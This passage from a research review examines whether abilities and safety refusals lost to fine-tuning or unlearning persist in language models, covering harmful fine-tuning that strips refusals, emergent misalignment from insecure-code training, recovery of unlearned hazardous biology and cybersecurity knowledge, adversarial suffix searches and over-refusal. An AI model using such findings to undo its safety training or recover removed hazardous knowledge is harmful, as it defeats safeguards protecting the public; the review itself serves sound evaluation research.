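The changes were also uneven across subjects. The score in mathematics rose from 54.4% to 69.6%, while the score in a category called "culture" fell from 66.9% to 47.0%. (This category contains only two tasks, one about sports and one about film recommendations.)

Guessing can create some of these changes. A model may guess an answer correctly the first time and incorrectly the second, without having forgotten anything. For questions with k options, Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of questions that change from right to wrong in this way as

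(1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

and subtract it from the observed losses. This correction is probably too small. Suppose that a model knows 60% of the answers to a four-choice test and guesses the rest each time. It scores 70% on both occasions. On average, 7.5% of the questions change from right to wrong by chance (40% × 1/4 × 3/4), but the formula subtracts only 3%. The remaining 4.5% looks like forgetting, even though the model's knowledge hasn't changed.

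A second check makes it less likely that guessing explains most of the result. Harmon and colleagues ran each test at least three times and counted only the questions on which pairs of runs agreed, both before and after training. This rule makes chance changes much rarer, but the overall patterns stayed the same.

Comparing answers question by question matters most when the original score is well below 100%. In the biography experiment, the model originally answered almost every question correctly, so few wrong answers could become right and hide losses. But one of Doshi and Stickland's unlearned models recovered its original biology score, which was only about 66%. With that total, up to a third of the questions could have changed from right to wrong, offset by as many that changed from wrong to right.

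If no model that never learned the material is available, researchers can also create a rough control by dividing the test questions into those the model answered correctly before fine-tuning and those it didn't. If re-adaptation restores accuracy on the first group but leaves the second near chance, the recovery probably depends on earlier knowledge. If both groups reach similar scores, the recovery data may have taught the answers. The control is only rough because the questions the model originally got wrong may be harder to learn.

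## Testing the recovery of skills and safety behaviour

Facts such as random birthdays suit this test because researchers can split them into independent halves. Refusals don't split this way, because a model trained to refuse to help with a burglary will probably also refuse to help with a forgery, even if it had never refused anything before.

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, a chat model with safety training, until it complied with 95.2% of harmful requests. They then trained it for ten passes on a single refusal. A refusal about privacy violations reduced compliance to 1.2%, one about malware to 16.4%, and a more general one to zero. The test covered many kinds of harm, so each refusal affected behaviour far outside its own subject.

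The data used to recover a behaviour nearly always imply something about the tested items, so showing that the behaviour survived fine-tuning requires a comparison with a model that never learned it.

### Ten refusals

Before their biography experiment, Zheng and colleagues ran a smaller one on safety. Llama-2-7B-Chat initially refused all 520 harmful requests in the AdvBench collection. After they fine-tuned it for ten steps on ten examples, none of them explicitly toxic, it refused only one request, or about 0.2%.

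The recovery data consisted of ten harmful requests from outside AdvBench, paired with refusals written by the undamaged model. After ten more training steps on these examples, the damaged model refused all but four of the AdvBench requests (99.2%).

The score counts only refusals of harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get 100%. The recovery examples could encourage this kind of over-refusal, because in one of the ten the user asks how to evict a tenant legally, and the reply declines to explain how to do it illegally. A test on harmless requests would show whether the model had regained its old judgement or only a readiness to refuse.

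Zheng and colleagues also tried freezing the model's bottom layers during the damaging step. With six layers frozen, the model still refused almost 99% of the requests afterwards. This suggests that the damage depended on changes to those layers, but it doesn't show how much the model can learn from ten refusals.

In their introduction, they write that training on "irrelevant tasks" can also restore old performance. The evidence for this comes from a separate experiment on other skills, but in the safety experiment all the recovery data were refusals. Training on ten ordinary requests with helpful answers would have been a useful comparison, because practice at refusing could not explain a recovery in that case.

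### The argument from small data

Developers typically use more than 100,000 examples for safety training, and Zheng and colleagues find it implausible that ten examples could cancel all of it. The same reasoning applies to recovery:

1. The original safety training took more than 100,000 examples.
2. Ten examples cannot teach what those 100,000 taught.
3. After ten examples, the safety score is back.

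Therefore most of the safety training must have survived.

Step 2 is the weak point, because the number of examples a developer used is not necessarily the number a model needs, and the benchmark may measure only a small part of what the developer taught. Safety training covers many fine distinctions, such as when a question about medicines is dangerous, but AdvBench mostly tests the simple rule of refusing plainly harmful requests.

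The argument would be very strong for birthdays. Specifying one date out of 67,200 takes about 16 bits of information, so a thousand birthdays take about 16,000 bits, and ten examples about other people contain none of that information. A rule like "refuse plainly harmful requests" takes far less information to specify if the model can already recognise harm.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure how much a model takes from its training data. Before each training example, one records how many bits the model would need to encode the correct answer. An answer the model expects costs few bits, and a surprising one costs many. Excess description length is the total cost during training minus the cost of the same number of answers under the final model:

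EDL = Σ −log₂ pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ) − n × L

Here pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ) is the probability the model assigns to the i-th answer just before training on it, n is the number of answers, and L is the average number of bits needed to encode an answer at the end of training. Suppose the first of ten refusals takes 40 bits to encode, the second takes 10, and the other eight take 5 each, for a total of 90 bits. If encoding each refusal with the final model still takes 5 bits, or 50 in all, the excess description length is 40 bits.

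*Bits That Count* (2026) uses this measure to separate eliciting an existing capability from teaching a new one. Eliciting a capability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and a few bits from a single example were sometimes enough to bring out much of a model's best performance.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) instead limits how many of the model's weights can change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. At 16 bits per weight, a hundred weights hold at most 1,600 bits, so most of the skill behind such a gain must already have been in the model.

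These results support part of the argument from small data. If a few examples produce a large improvement on a demanding task, the model probably already had most of the ability the task requires. But the results don't show when the model learned it. A chat model could have learned to refuse in safety training, or earlier, from its pretraining text.

### The model that never had safety training

Some evidence supports the earlier origin. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) examines Olmo-3-7B-Base, a model that has been pretrained but not yet trained to be a chat assistant. When asked how to kill a Python process (stop a program), the model did not refuse in any of eight attempts. Adding a short cue to the prompt could make it refuse this harmless request, and cues could also stop it from refusing a harmful one. A cue doesn't change the model's weights, so the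 model must already have been able to produce refusals.

The never-learned control for the ten-refusal experiment would be a similar model trained to follow instructions on data without any refusals, then trained on the same ten refusals. This model would have to score well below 99% on AdvBench for the recovery to be evidence that safety training had survived.

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) comes fairly close to this control. Mixing as few as 100 safety examples into 20,000 general instructions made harmful responses less common. So a model can start to learn safer behaviour from far fewer than 100,000 examples, even when they make up only 0.5% of its training data. But the experiment doesn't show whether ten would be enough. Ten refusals repeated ten times, with nothing else in between, could have a stronger effect than their number suggests. Adding too many safety examples made the models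 refuse harmless requests, which is another reason to test for that after a recovery.

The experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest more directly that recovery data can add refusals. The table shows the share of harmful requests that three models complied with.

| Model | Before damage | After damage | After training on one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
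| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

All three models ended up safer than they were originally, as happened in all 39 combinations of model, damage and test that Zhang and colleagues report in this comparison. Undoing the damage could at best have returned Mistral to its original 23.6%, so the single refusal must also have made it refuse requests it had originally answered. The undamaged models should therefore get the same training, which is also needed to calculate the recovery rate.

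Zhang and colleagues also varied the damage, using 10, 100 or 1,000 harmful examples, and recovery took no more than ten passes in each case. They rightly see this as a sign that recovery is robust, but it doesn't show that the original safety training was still intact after 1,000 harmful examples. The result would look the same if refusing were quick to learn from scratch.

### Recovery after unrelated training

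Training on a different task avoids much of this problem. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct in sequence on the eight tasks of TRACE, a continual-learning benchmark. After each task, they retested the model on the earlier ones. The table shows results for three of the tasks: judging the opinion in Chinese social media posts, judging the tone of central-bank discussions, and answering school science questions.

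| Stage | Opinion | Central-bank tone | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after training on the task itself | 56.6% | 71.3% | 59.3% |
| After the science task | 0.0% | 0.0% | 59.3% |
| After the first arithmetic task | 41.8% | 62.4% | 24.5% |
| After the second arithmetic task | 43.3% | 66.6% | 22.4% |
| After simplifying German news | 45.9% | 56.4% | 23.9% |

Both tasks on which performance collapsed involve choosing from a few labels, so a score of zero is below chance. Like the unlearned models that fell below chance on biology questions, this model had probably stopped giving usable answers. Training on arithmetic could move it back towards an acceptable form of answer, even though it can't teach the model to interpret a central bank's tone.

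This is good evidence that the model could still judge tone when it scored zero, but weaker evidence that it retained what it had learned from the TRACE training. Llama 3 may have been able to judge tone before it saw any of these tasks, and its score at that point would be the natural control. The score of 41.8% on the opinion task is also not far above the 33% expected from guessing among three equally common labels.

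The science score fell to about 24% and stayed there through three more tasks. Freezing some of the bottom layers prevented the two collapses to zero but not this drop. Unrelated training can therefore reveal that an ability remains, but it does not reliably restore it.

Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, ran a more deliberate test of this kind on mathematical reasoning. Sheikh trained two copies of Qwen3.5-9B-Base to reason before answering, using the model's own correct solutions. One copy was trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and the other on 4,480 once each. Both then solved about 95% of 221 competition problems.

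Sheikh next trained each copy for only 20 updates on general instructions. The copy that had been trained on repeated solutions fell to 59.3%, while the other stayed at 94.7%. After 20 updates on puzzles with answers but no reasoning, which reward a model for skipping its reasoning, the scores were 22.5% and 94.8%. The tests started each response inside the reasoning section, so the repeated-solutions copy's low scores were not just due to skipping that section. Its reasoning often stopped after a few lines or repeated itself.

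Sheikh re-adapted the copy that had lost accuracy by training it on correct solutions to new problems, then measured how much of the gap between the two copies closed. Five updates closed 98% of the gap after fine-tuning on the general instructions, and about as much after fine-tuning on the puzzles. The copy that had kept its accuracy barely changed under the same training, so the solutions don't simply improve any model trained on them.

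New solutions could still teach the model some mathematics, so Sheikh repeated the test with responses to ordinary chat prompts, which showed the format of reasoning but contained almost no mathematics. Twenty updates on these responses closed 98% of the gap after fine-tuning on the general instructions and 97% after fine-tuning on the puzzles. This is the most convincing recovery of a skill described here, because the recovery data could teach so little of the skill's content. Refusals are harder to test this way, because the form of a refusal is most of what a safety benchmark measures.

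The result concerns a skill from pretraining, since the base model already solved 94.7% of the problems when it reasoned. Sheikh also taught models to multiply five-digit numbers in base 7, which the base model could almost never do. The same 20 updates on general instructions erased that skill in every version, so the recovery in mathematics can't be used to predict what would happen with a newly taught skill.

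### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

Fine-tuning can also make a model behave badly on subjects far from its fine-tuning data. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means bad aims. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. When they then asked it 44 unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, more than 10% of its answers showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

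Training for 35 steps, with four examples per step, reversed the misalignment. Training on secure code left 0.1% of answers misaligned, which was a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice left 0.5% misaligned.

The health advice overlapped with the test, since ten of the 44 test questions were about health, although it seems the more impressive of the two because it has nothing to do with code. Secure code overlapped less because it contains no advice on how to live or how to rule the world. It could still have taught the model something general, such as to give careful and correct answers.

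Wang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. It scored 7%, mostly because of a few narrow problems, and did not show broad misalignment. A model can therefore answer most of these questions decently without refusal training, so the return of decent answers doesn't show that refusal training survived. This version is only a partial control, because OpenAI had also trained it to answer every request and it didn't go through the 35 recovery steps.

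A later study suggests that the aligned behaviour was still available in such models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) restored misaligned versions of open models to near-normal behaviour by adjusting single internal features, without retraining.

The 0.1% figure overstates the recovery in GPT-4o. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour became less common, but some kinds were still above their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Its general behaviour had recovered better than its specific habit of writing insecure code, which it had learned from the damaging data.

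### General ability and reinforcement learning

Developers often train a reasoning model in two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce supplied answers. In the second, reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and a program rewards the good ones. Some researchers have found that reinforcement learning restores abilities that supervised fine-tuning had damaged.

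Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, studied this with a card game in which the model has to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. In training, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. To test whether the model can still do the arithmetic under a different rule, the researchers count them as 11, 12 and 13. With the cards 1, 3, king and 6, the answer changes from (10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1) to (6 × (13 − 1)) ÷ 3.

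During supervised fine-tuning, accuracy under the training rule kept rising, while accuracy under the new rule peaked early and then fell. An earlier paper on the same game, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, gives the scores under the new rule:

| Model | Early peak | End of supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Share of drop reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
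| Llama 3.2 11B | 17.52% | 8.97% | 15.38% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.67% | 17.09% | 19.66% | 99.6% |

Qwen's small drop and nearly complete recovery could easily be chance. These percentages fit a test of 234 puzzles, which would mean that Qwen went from 46 correct answers to 40 and back to 46. Llama's drop from 41 to 21 and rise to 36 is better evidence that lost performance can be recovered.

Whether reinforcement learning helped depended on when it started. In a later series of runs with Qwen, it raised accuracy under the new rule from every checkpoint tested between steps 400 and 1,100 of supervised fine-tuning, and lowered accuracy from every earlier or later checkpoint. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the method's need for a balance of successes and failures, since a model that almost always fails or almost always succeeds gets too little guidance.

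They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly restores ability, because it rarely took a model above its early peak. This is some evidence for their conclusion, but practice could also teach a model some arithmetic without taking it past that peak. In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026), reinforcement learning improved models' results on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of DNA, RNA and protein problems, with the largest gains on the unfamiliar ones. We would expect gains on both if the training taught the models something new as well as restoring what they had lost.

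Jin and colleagues also tested on ordinary benchmarks. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on worked reasoning and then trained it on mathematics with reinforcement learning. The model scored its highest average across the six benchmarks below before any fine-tuning.

| Benchmark | Original model | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (advanced science) | 33.9 | 32.8 | 33.9 |
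| IFEval (following instructions) | 61.4 | 52.1 | 52.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 67.1 | 65.7 | 71.4 |
| SuperGPQA (many subjects) | 27.7 | 26.4 | 32.1 |
| Safety | 74.5 | 70.1 | 72.9 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 67.0 | 59.5 | 65.2 |
| Average | 55.3 | 51.1 | 54.6 |

Reinforcement learning reversed 85% of the drop in the average score. But the model regained almost none of its lost ability to follow instructions, which was the largest of the six losses. The average recovered so much partly because two benchmarks ended more than four points above their original scores. If gains beyond the original scores don't count, reinforcement learning reversed only half of the drop.

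## When performance does not come back

In the last of these experiments, reinforcement learning on mathematics left the model hardly any better at following instructions than before. That ability may have been gone, but a failed recovery can have several causes:

- The knowledge is no longer in the weights.
- The retraining was too short, badly tuned or based on unsuitable data.
- The model can no longer learn well.
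- The earlier training hid the knowledge in a way that this kind of retraining is slow to undo.

Failure to recover performance is strong evidence that knowledge is lost only if retraining would probably have worked had the knowledge still been there. Suppose retraining would restore performance 90% of the time if the knowledge were hidden and 5% of the time if it were lost. Failure is then 9.5 times as likely if the knowledge is lost (95%) as if it is hidden (10%). If retraining would restore performance only 30% of the time when the knowledge is hidden, the ratio falls to about 1.4 (95% to 70%), and failure is only weak evidence of loss.

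### Retraining that stops too soon

Whether performance comes back can depend on the amount of retraining alone. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) used a hundred successive rounds of gradient ascent to make Yi-6B, a language model with six billion weights, unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code. Its accuracy on these texts fell from 78.9% to zero. They then retrained copies of the model on three kinds of data. The table shows each copy's accuracy on the unlearned texts after retraining, and the amount of retraining data as a share of the unlearned set.

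| Amount of data | Unlearned texts | Similar texts | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Training on unrelated text restored most of the accuracy when the run used ten times as much text as the smallest one. The smallest run alone would have made the loss seem permanent.

These figures are more useful for estimating retraining budgets than for judging what the model retained. Much of the score probably reflects general skill with prose and code, which training on almost any readable text could restore. Separating that skill from retained knowledge would require a control using material the model never learned.

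### Retraining a broken model

Unlearning can also damage a model so badly that even retraining on the tested material does not restore its performance. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues trained Yi-6B on random labels instead of the correct ones, once with a small learning rate and once with a rate six times larger. They then retrained both versions on all the unlearned texts. Each cell shows accuracy before and after retraining.

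| Test | Original model | Small learning rate | Large learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned texts | 78.9% | 0.1% → 80.8% | 0.0% → 4.3% |
| Other texts | 65.5% | 0.4% → 65.3% | 0.0% → 2.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 73.1% | 19.1% → 71.8% | 20.9% → 19.7% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 39.6% | 0.0% → 39.2% | 0.0% → 0.0% |

Before retraining, the two versions looked equally ruined. With the small learning rate, almost everything came back, including arithmetic, which abstracts and code are unlikely to have taught. That is better evidence of hidden ability than the recovery on the unlearned texts, which the model had just practised. (The practice may also be why the score ended above the original. Xu and colleagues suggest instead that unlearning followed by retraining can strengthen what a model knows, but they would need to give the undamaged model the same practice to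 show it.)

With the large learning rate, none of the lost performance came back. The model couldn't do anything else either, so this doesn't show that it had lost these particular texts.

Xu and colleagues call forgetting catastrophic if performance also collapses on material the model should have kept, and irreversible if retraining leaves a large loss on the unlearned material. They limit the retraining data to the size of the unlearned set, so "irreversible" means only that retraining on that much data did not reverse the loss.

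The main experiments showed no forgetting that was irreversible without being catastrophic. The closest case came from a method that changes only the most influential weights. It lowered accuracy on the unlearned texts to 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated text raised that accuracy only to 31.5%, while accuracy on other texts stayed above 50%. The paper calls this case "seemingly" irreversible. That caution is right because the retraining here used only other material, and in the main experiments a tenth of the unlearned texts had been enough to restore performance.

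The researchers also looked for a measurement that could predict, before any retraining, whether performance would return. In each layer, they found the two directions along which the original model's hidden states varied most, and measured how far unlearning had moved the average hidden state in that plane. They averaged this distance over the layers. After gradient ascent on Yi-6B with a large learning rate, the average distance was 133, and retraining failed to restore performance. With two smaller learning rates, it was about 12 and 10, and retraining worked.

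The distance is less reliable across unlearning methods. One unlearned version of Llama 3 8B Instruct had a distance of 2.56 and recovered to 77.2%, while another had a distance of 1.26 and recovered to 43.6%.

### Mistaking collapse for resistance

A broken model can look like a success for unlearning, because its score on the unwanted material stays low whatever the retraining. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, tested this with 11 unlearning methods for hazardous knowledge, applied to Llama 3.1 8B. They retrained every resulting model on 50 documents from the unlearned material, with five passes and the same settings each time. Their measure of recovery was

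gain = accuracy after retraining − accuracy after unlearning

averaged over the WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity. The table shows five of the methods. The original model scored 69.8% in biology, 44.2% in cybersecurity and 65.7% on general questions.

| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | General questions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive-RMU (a variant of RMU) | 26.9% → 68.7% | 25.6% → 44.2% | 61.4% → 64.6% | 0.302 |
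| RMU | 32.9% → 69.4% | 25.9% → 44.1% | 64.7% → 64.6% | 0.274 |
| DPO | 64.1% → 69.8% | 39.3% → 45.3% | 64.1% → 65.7% | 0.059 |
| ATU | 69.8% → 70.5% | 44.1% → 44.0% | 65.7% → 66.5% | 0.003 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% → 24.7% | 26.6% → 26.6% | 26.8% → 28.7% | 0.000 |

Gradient ascent resisted retraining perfectly by this measure, but its model was close to guessing on every subject, both before and after retraining. Before retraining, the gradient ascent and gradient difference models each answered 314 of 1,273 biology questions and 528 of 1,987 cybersecurity questions correctly, so both had probably started to choose the same letter every time.

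A small gain can also mean that little performance had been lost. ATU had hardly changed the model, and DPO's gain of 0.059 more than made up for its drop. The reversible share distinguishes a small loss from an irreversible one. It is about 99% for RMU, 98% for Adaptive-RMU, slightly above 100% for DPO and zero for gradient ascent. It is meaningless for ATU, because there was no real drop.

Ataee and Triantafillou also asked whether changes inside a model were related to its recovery. For each weight, they measured how strongly the model's error on a text responded to a small change in that weight, and calculated how much unlearning had changed these sensitivities. Across the 11 models, those with larger changes on the unlearned material tended to have larger gains (a rank correlation of 0.65, p = 0.03).

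Much of this correlation comes from three methods that barely changed the model and so left nothing to recover. Among the five that changed the model without breaking it, the published figures give a rank correlation of −0.3, but five models are too few to draw a conclusion. The change on general text is more useful, because it was above 11% in the three broken models and at most 2.2% in the others. A simple test of general knowledge separates the same two groups, as the broken models scored at most 27% and the others at least 60%.

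A collapse doesn't always prevent recovery, either. When Ataee and Triantafillou applied gradient ascent to another model, Zephyr 7B, it also did no better than guessing on general questions, but the same retraining recovered about 55% of the performance it had lost on the unlearned material. They tested only one learning rate and one training budget, and they acknowledge that stronger retraining would recover more. The broken Llama models might also have recovered with stronger retraining.

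### Loss of plasticity

A model can also fail to recover because its ability to learn anything new has declined, which researchers call loss of plasticity. This differs from a general collapse, since a model might still answer ordinary questions well but need far more training than before to learn a new fact.

Performance may not come back if part of the network has stopped learning. This can happen in networks whose units output zero whenever their input is below a threshold. If training pushes a unit below its threshold for every example, small changes to its incoming weights no longer affect the output, so further training has no signal for adjusting them.

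The version of Yi-6B that scored 4.3% after retraining on the tested texts may have lost plasticity, but the score doesn't settle this, because a newly created network would also have learned little from such a short run. Testing for lost plasticity requires teaching the damaged and undamaged models the same new material and comparing how much training each needs. If the undamaged model learns a set of invented birthdays in 200 steps and the damaged one needs 2,000, a 200-step re-adaptation was probably too short to restore anything.

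Severe damage also makes controls uninformative, as when one of Zhou's recipes for stronger forgetting left both models guessing.

### Changes that retraining reverses slowly

Some unlearning methods, such as the one by Xiao and colleagues, leave a model that works normally and still resists retraining. That method avoids the few directions along which hidden states vary most, the dominant components, and concentrates on the rest, the minor components. For each direction, the researchers measured how much of the change from unlearning the retraining reversed:

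reversed share = (u − r) / (u − o)

Here o, u and r are a hidden state's positions along that direction in the original, unlearned and retrained models. If unlearning moves a hidden state from 5 to 1 and retraining moves it back to 4.6, the share is (1 − 4.6) / (1 − 5) = 90%. The share was much lower for minor components than for dominant ones.

In a simplified model in which hidden states move in proportion to small changes in the weights, they derive

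reversed share ≈ 1 − e^(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the variance of the hidden states along the direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. Suppose the variance along one direction is 100 times the variance along another. When retraining has reversed 90% of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 2% along the second. Getting to 90% there would take 100 times as many steps.

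By this formula, enough retraining would eventually restore the lost performance. Xiao and colleagues give a second reason why more retraining may not be enough. Texts on the same topic are similar along the dominant components, so the corrections from different training examples add up. Along the minor components, each example needs its own correction, and these largely cancel in a batch. Retraining on half of the facts therefore does little to recover the details of the other half.

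An experiment with three versions of the method supports the idea that the choice of directions matters. The versions steered unlearning away from the 32 most dominant directions, 32 directions further down the ranking, or 32 random ones. After retraining, accuracy on held-out cybersecurity questions was 31.6%, 36.9% and 37.6%, respectively, compared with 37.2% without any steering. The differences in biology were smaller, at 26.4% for the first version and just under 30% for the rest.

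### Whether resistance is evidence of removal

Slow recovery does not show that the information is gone. The formula describes how quickly hidden states return to their old positions, but a hidden state in a new position can still carry the fact. If a method only swapped pairs of minor components in one layer, retraining would be slow to undo the swaps, according to the theory above. Yet anyone with a list of the pairs could reverse them immediately and get every answer back. The same problem arises if a method hides each fact separately, in its own place.

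Still, Xiao and colleagues' strongest results are much better evidence than a failure to recover in a broken model. Their best version scored 64.7% on MMLU after unlearning cybersecurity, compared with 65.1% originally, so it was clearly not broken. For the WMDP questions, they retrained for 100 passes, averaged accuracy over stretches of ten passes and reported the best stretch, so a short run or an unlucky stopping point is unlikely to explain the failure to recover.

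A more direct attack trained the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's internal activity on the recovery data. A real attacker with the original model would not need to do this, but it is a demanding test. When the model had been unlearned with gradient ascent, the attack raised accuracy on the held-out cybersecurity questions from 25.2% to 58.6%. When it had been unlearned with the new method, accuracy rose only from 25.8% to 28.7%. Either little usable knowledge was left, or whatever was hiding it differed so much from fact to fact that the recovery data couldn't help recover the held-out facts.

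### When new knowledge needs the space

Limited storage makes some forgetting unavoidable. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) starts from earlier estimates that a language model can store about 2 to 4 bits per weight. A model with six million weights could then hold 12 to 24 million bits, or 1.5 to 3 megabytes. Once it is full, it can store new information only by overwriting old information.

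They pretrained models of this size on English for different lengths of time, then fine-tuned them on Spanish with a penalty for changing their earlier predictions. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight could improve in Spanish without getting worse in English, but one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight could not. With a weak penalty, such heavily trained models learned Spanish but lost a lot of their English. With a strong penalty, they kept their English but failed to reach the Spanish target within 100 passes through the data.

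Marek and colleagues trained a small model on English and Spanish at once until it stopped improving, and no mixture of the two gave a low error on both, so the order of training wasn't the problem. This is the best evidence here of real loss. If no setting of the weights does well in both languages, a model that has become good at Spanish cannot still contain all of its English in hidden form. The evidence is indirect, though, because they measured average error on text rather than recall of individual facts, and they didn't try to bring the English back.

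Capacity also sets only a minimum on forgetting. Without a penalty, models with plenty of room forget too, and some of that forgetting may be reversible. The biography experiment by Zheng and colleagues probably came nowhere near its network's capacity. A person's five independent attributes take about 47 bits to specify, so the 120,000 people in pretraining and Task 1 require about 5.6 million bits. The network had at least nine layers, each with roughly seven million weights if it followed the standard design. At 2 bits per weight, it could hold more than 120 million bits. The names also take up space, but far too little to fill the rest.

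In a model with little spare capacity, re-adaptation may restore performance on the old task but reduce it on the new one. Researchers should therefore retest the model on the new task afterwards.

### Checks for a failed recovery

The first thing to vary is the retraining itself, using several learning rates and several step budgets, with more steps for lower rates. Marek and colleagues found that, at low learning rates, halving the rate roughly doubles the number of steps a model needs to reach a given error, so comparing all rates after 500 steps would put the low ones at a disadvantage. Testing the model throughout each run also helps, because performance can return and then fall again. The undamaged model and the never-learned control need to be retrained with the same learning rates and budgets.

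Another useful check is whether the model learned the recovery data. If it still can't answer the questions it was just trained on, there is no reason to expect it to do better on the others.

One can test plasticity by training the damaged and undamaged models on a new task unrelated to the lost material and comparing how many steps each needs to reach, say, 90% accuracy. Invented facts work well as the new material.

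Finally, researchers need to test the general ability of the original, damaged and retrained models. The test should cover several subjects and include some written answers, since a model that always picks the same letter can still get a quarter of four-choice questions right.

| General ability | New task | Old score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near chance | Little or no learning | Stays low | The model is broken, and the test can't show what happened to the old knowledge |
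| Normal | Slow learning | Stays low | The model has lost plasticity and needs a longer run |
| Normal | Normal learning | Still rising at the largest budget | The run was too short |
| Normal | Normal learning | Low at every rate and budget | The knowledge is gone, or these recovery data can't undo what hides it |

More retraining on the same data won't distinguish between the two possibilities in the last row. Using different recovery data might, and so might testing for the knowledge without changing the weights.

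## Checking the result without further training

Re-adaptation changes the weights being tested, so a recovered score can always include some new learning. Researchers can instead leave the fine-tuned model unchanged and look for the knowledge with better prompts or in the hidden states. They can also repair the weights directly, without training on old data. These methods need controls too, because a prompt search or a classifier trained on hidden states can itself supply the answer.

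### Prompts that bring back old answers

A new prompt, like the category names in Tulving and Pearlstone's experiment, changes the test without changing the memory. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2024) proposes that a model first infers which task a prompt calls for, and that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the new task without removing the old ability.

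Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, looked for such cases in models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on 15 classification tasks in sequence and trained it to explain its answers. Some of the later mistakes fit the idea well. When asked whether one sentence follows from another, one model replied "Health and Wellness", a topic label from a task it had learned more recently.

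In one experiment, Sun and colleagues started the model's reply with the opening of a correct explanation and let the model continue. The model did better with longer openings, but these are also more likely to give the answer away, so the researchers had GPT-4o judge how often the opening alone was enough to determine the answer.

| Model | Share of the explanation needed to restore the old score | Openings of that length that give away the answer |
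|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 40% | 24.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50% | 47% |
| Mistral 7B | 60% | 70% |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 80% | Not measured |

The full recoveries are therefore hard to interpret. The larger models partly recovered when given only the first 20% of the explanation, and fewer than one in twenty of these openings revealed the answer. This partial recovery is better evidence that they could still do some of the work themselves, although an opening can make one answer more likely without revealing it.

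The paper's main evidence comes from meaningless suffixes. For each task, the researchers took 100 questions that the model answered correctly before the later training but incorrectly after it. A search program added a string of tokens to the end of each question and repeatedly swapped tokens to make the model more likely to produce a target text, which was either the correct answer or the first fifth of a good explanation. One suffix consisted almost entirely of exclamation marks, with a few words such as "the" and "Fifth". With these suffixes, the models answered more than 90% of the questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered all of them correctly on one task.

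A person could learn nothing from these suffixes, but the search that produced them had a separate target for every question. The search might be able to push a model towards one of three labels whether or not the model can do the task. Sun and colleagues didn't try the search on a model that had never learned the tasks.

Their comparison of explanations is another reason for doubt. On the sentence task, the suffixes corrected the answers but brought back little of the wording of the model's original explanations. The overlap with that wording was 0.28 when the model had forgotten the task and 0.29 when it had a suffix, compared with 0.44 for a model that had replayed old examples during training.

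*Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) includes the missing control, though for a more powerful kind of search. A soft token is a list of numbers used in place of a word's embedding, and it need not match any real word. The test material came from TOFU, an unlearning benchmark about invented authors. Adding about three soft tokens to the end of a prompt was enough to make a model produce the wanted text whether or not it had trained on TOFU, so the method can't show whether a model knows the material.

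A fairer test would search for one suffix using half of the questions and try it on the other half. A short fixed string can't contain the answers to hundreds of unrelated questions.

### What a linear probe reads

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's hidden states while the network stays fixed. If the probe can predict the correct category, the hidden states still contain the necessary information, even if the network's output layer no longer uses it.

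Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, use probes to define representation forgetting:

representation forgetting = T(W_a f_a(X)) − T(W_b f_b(X))

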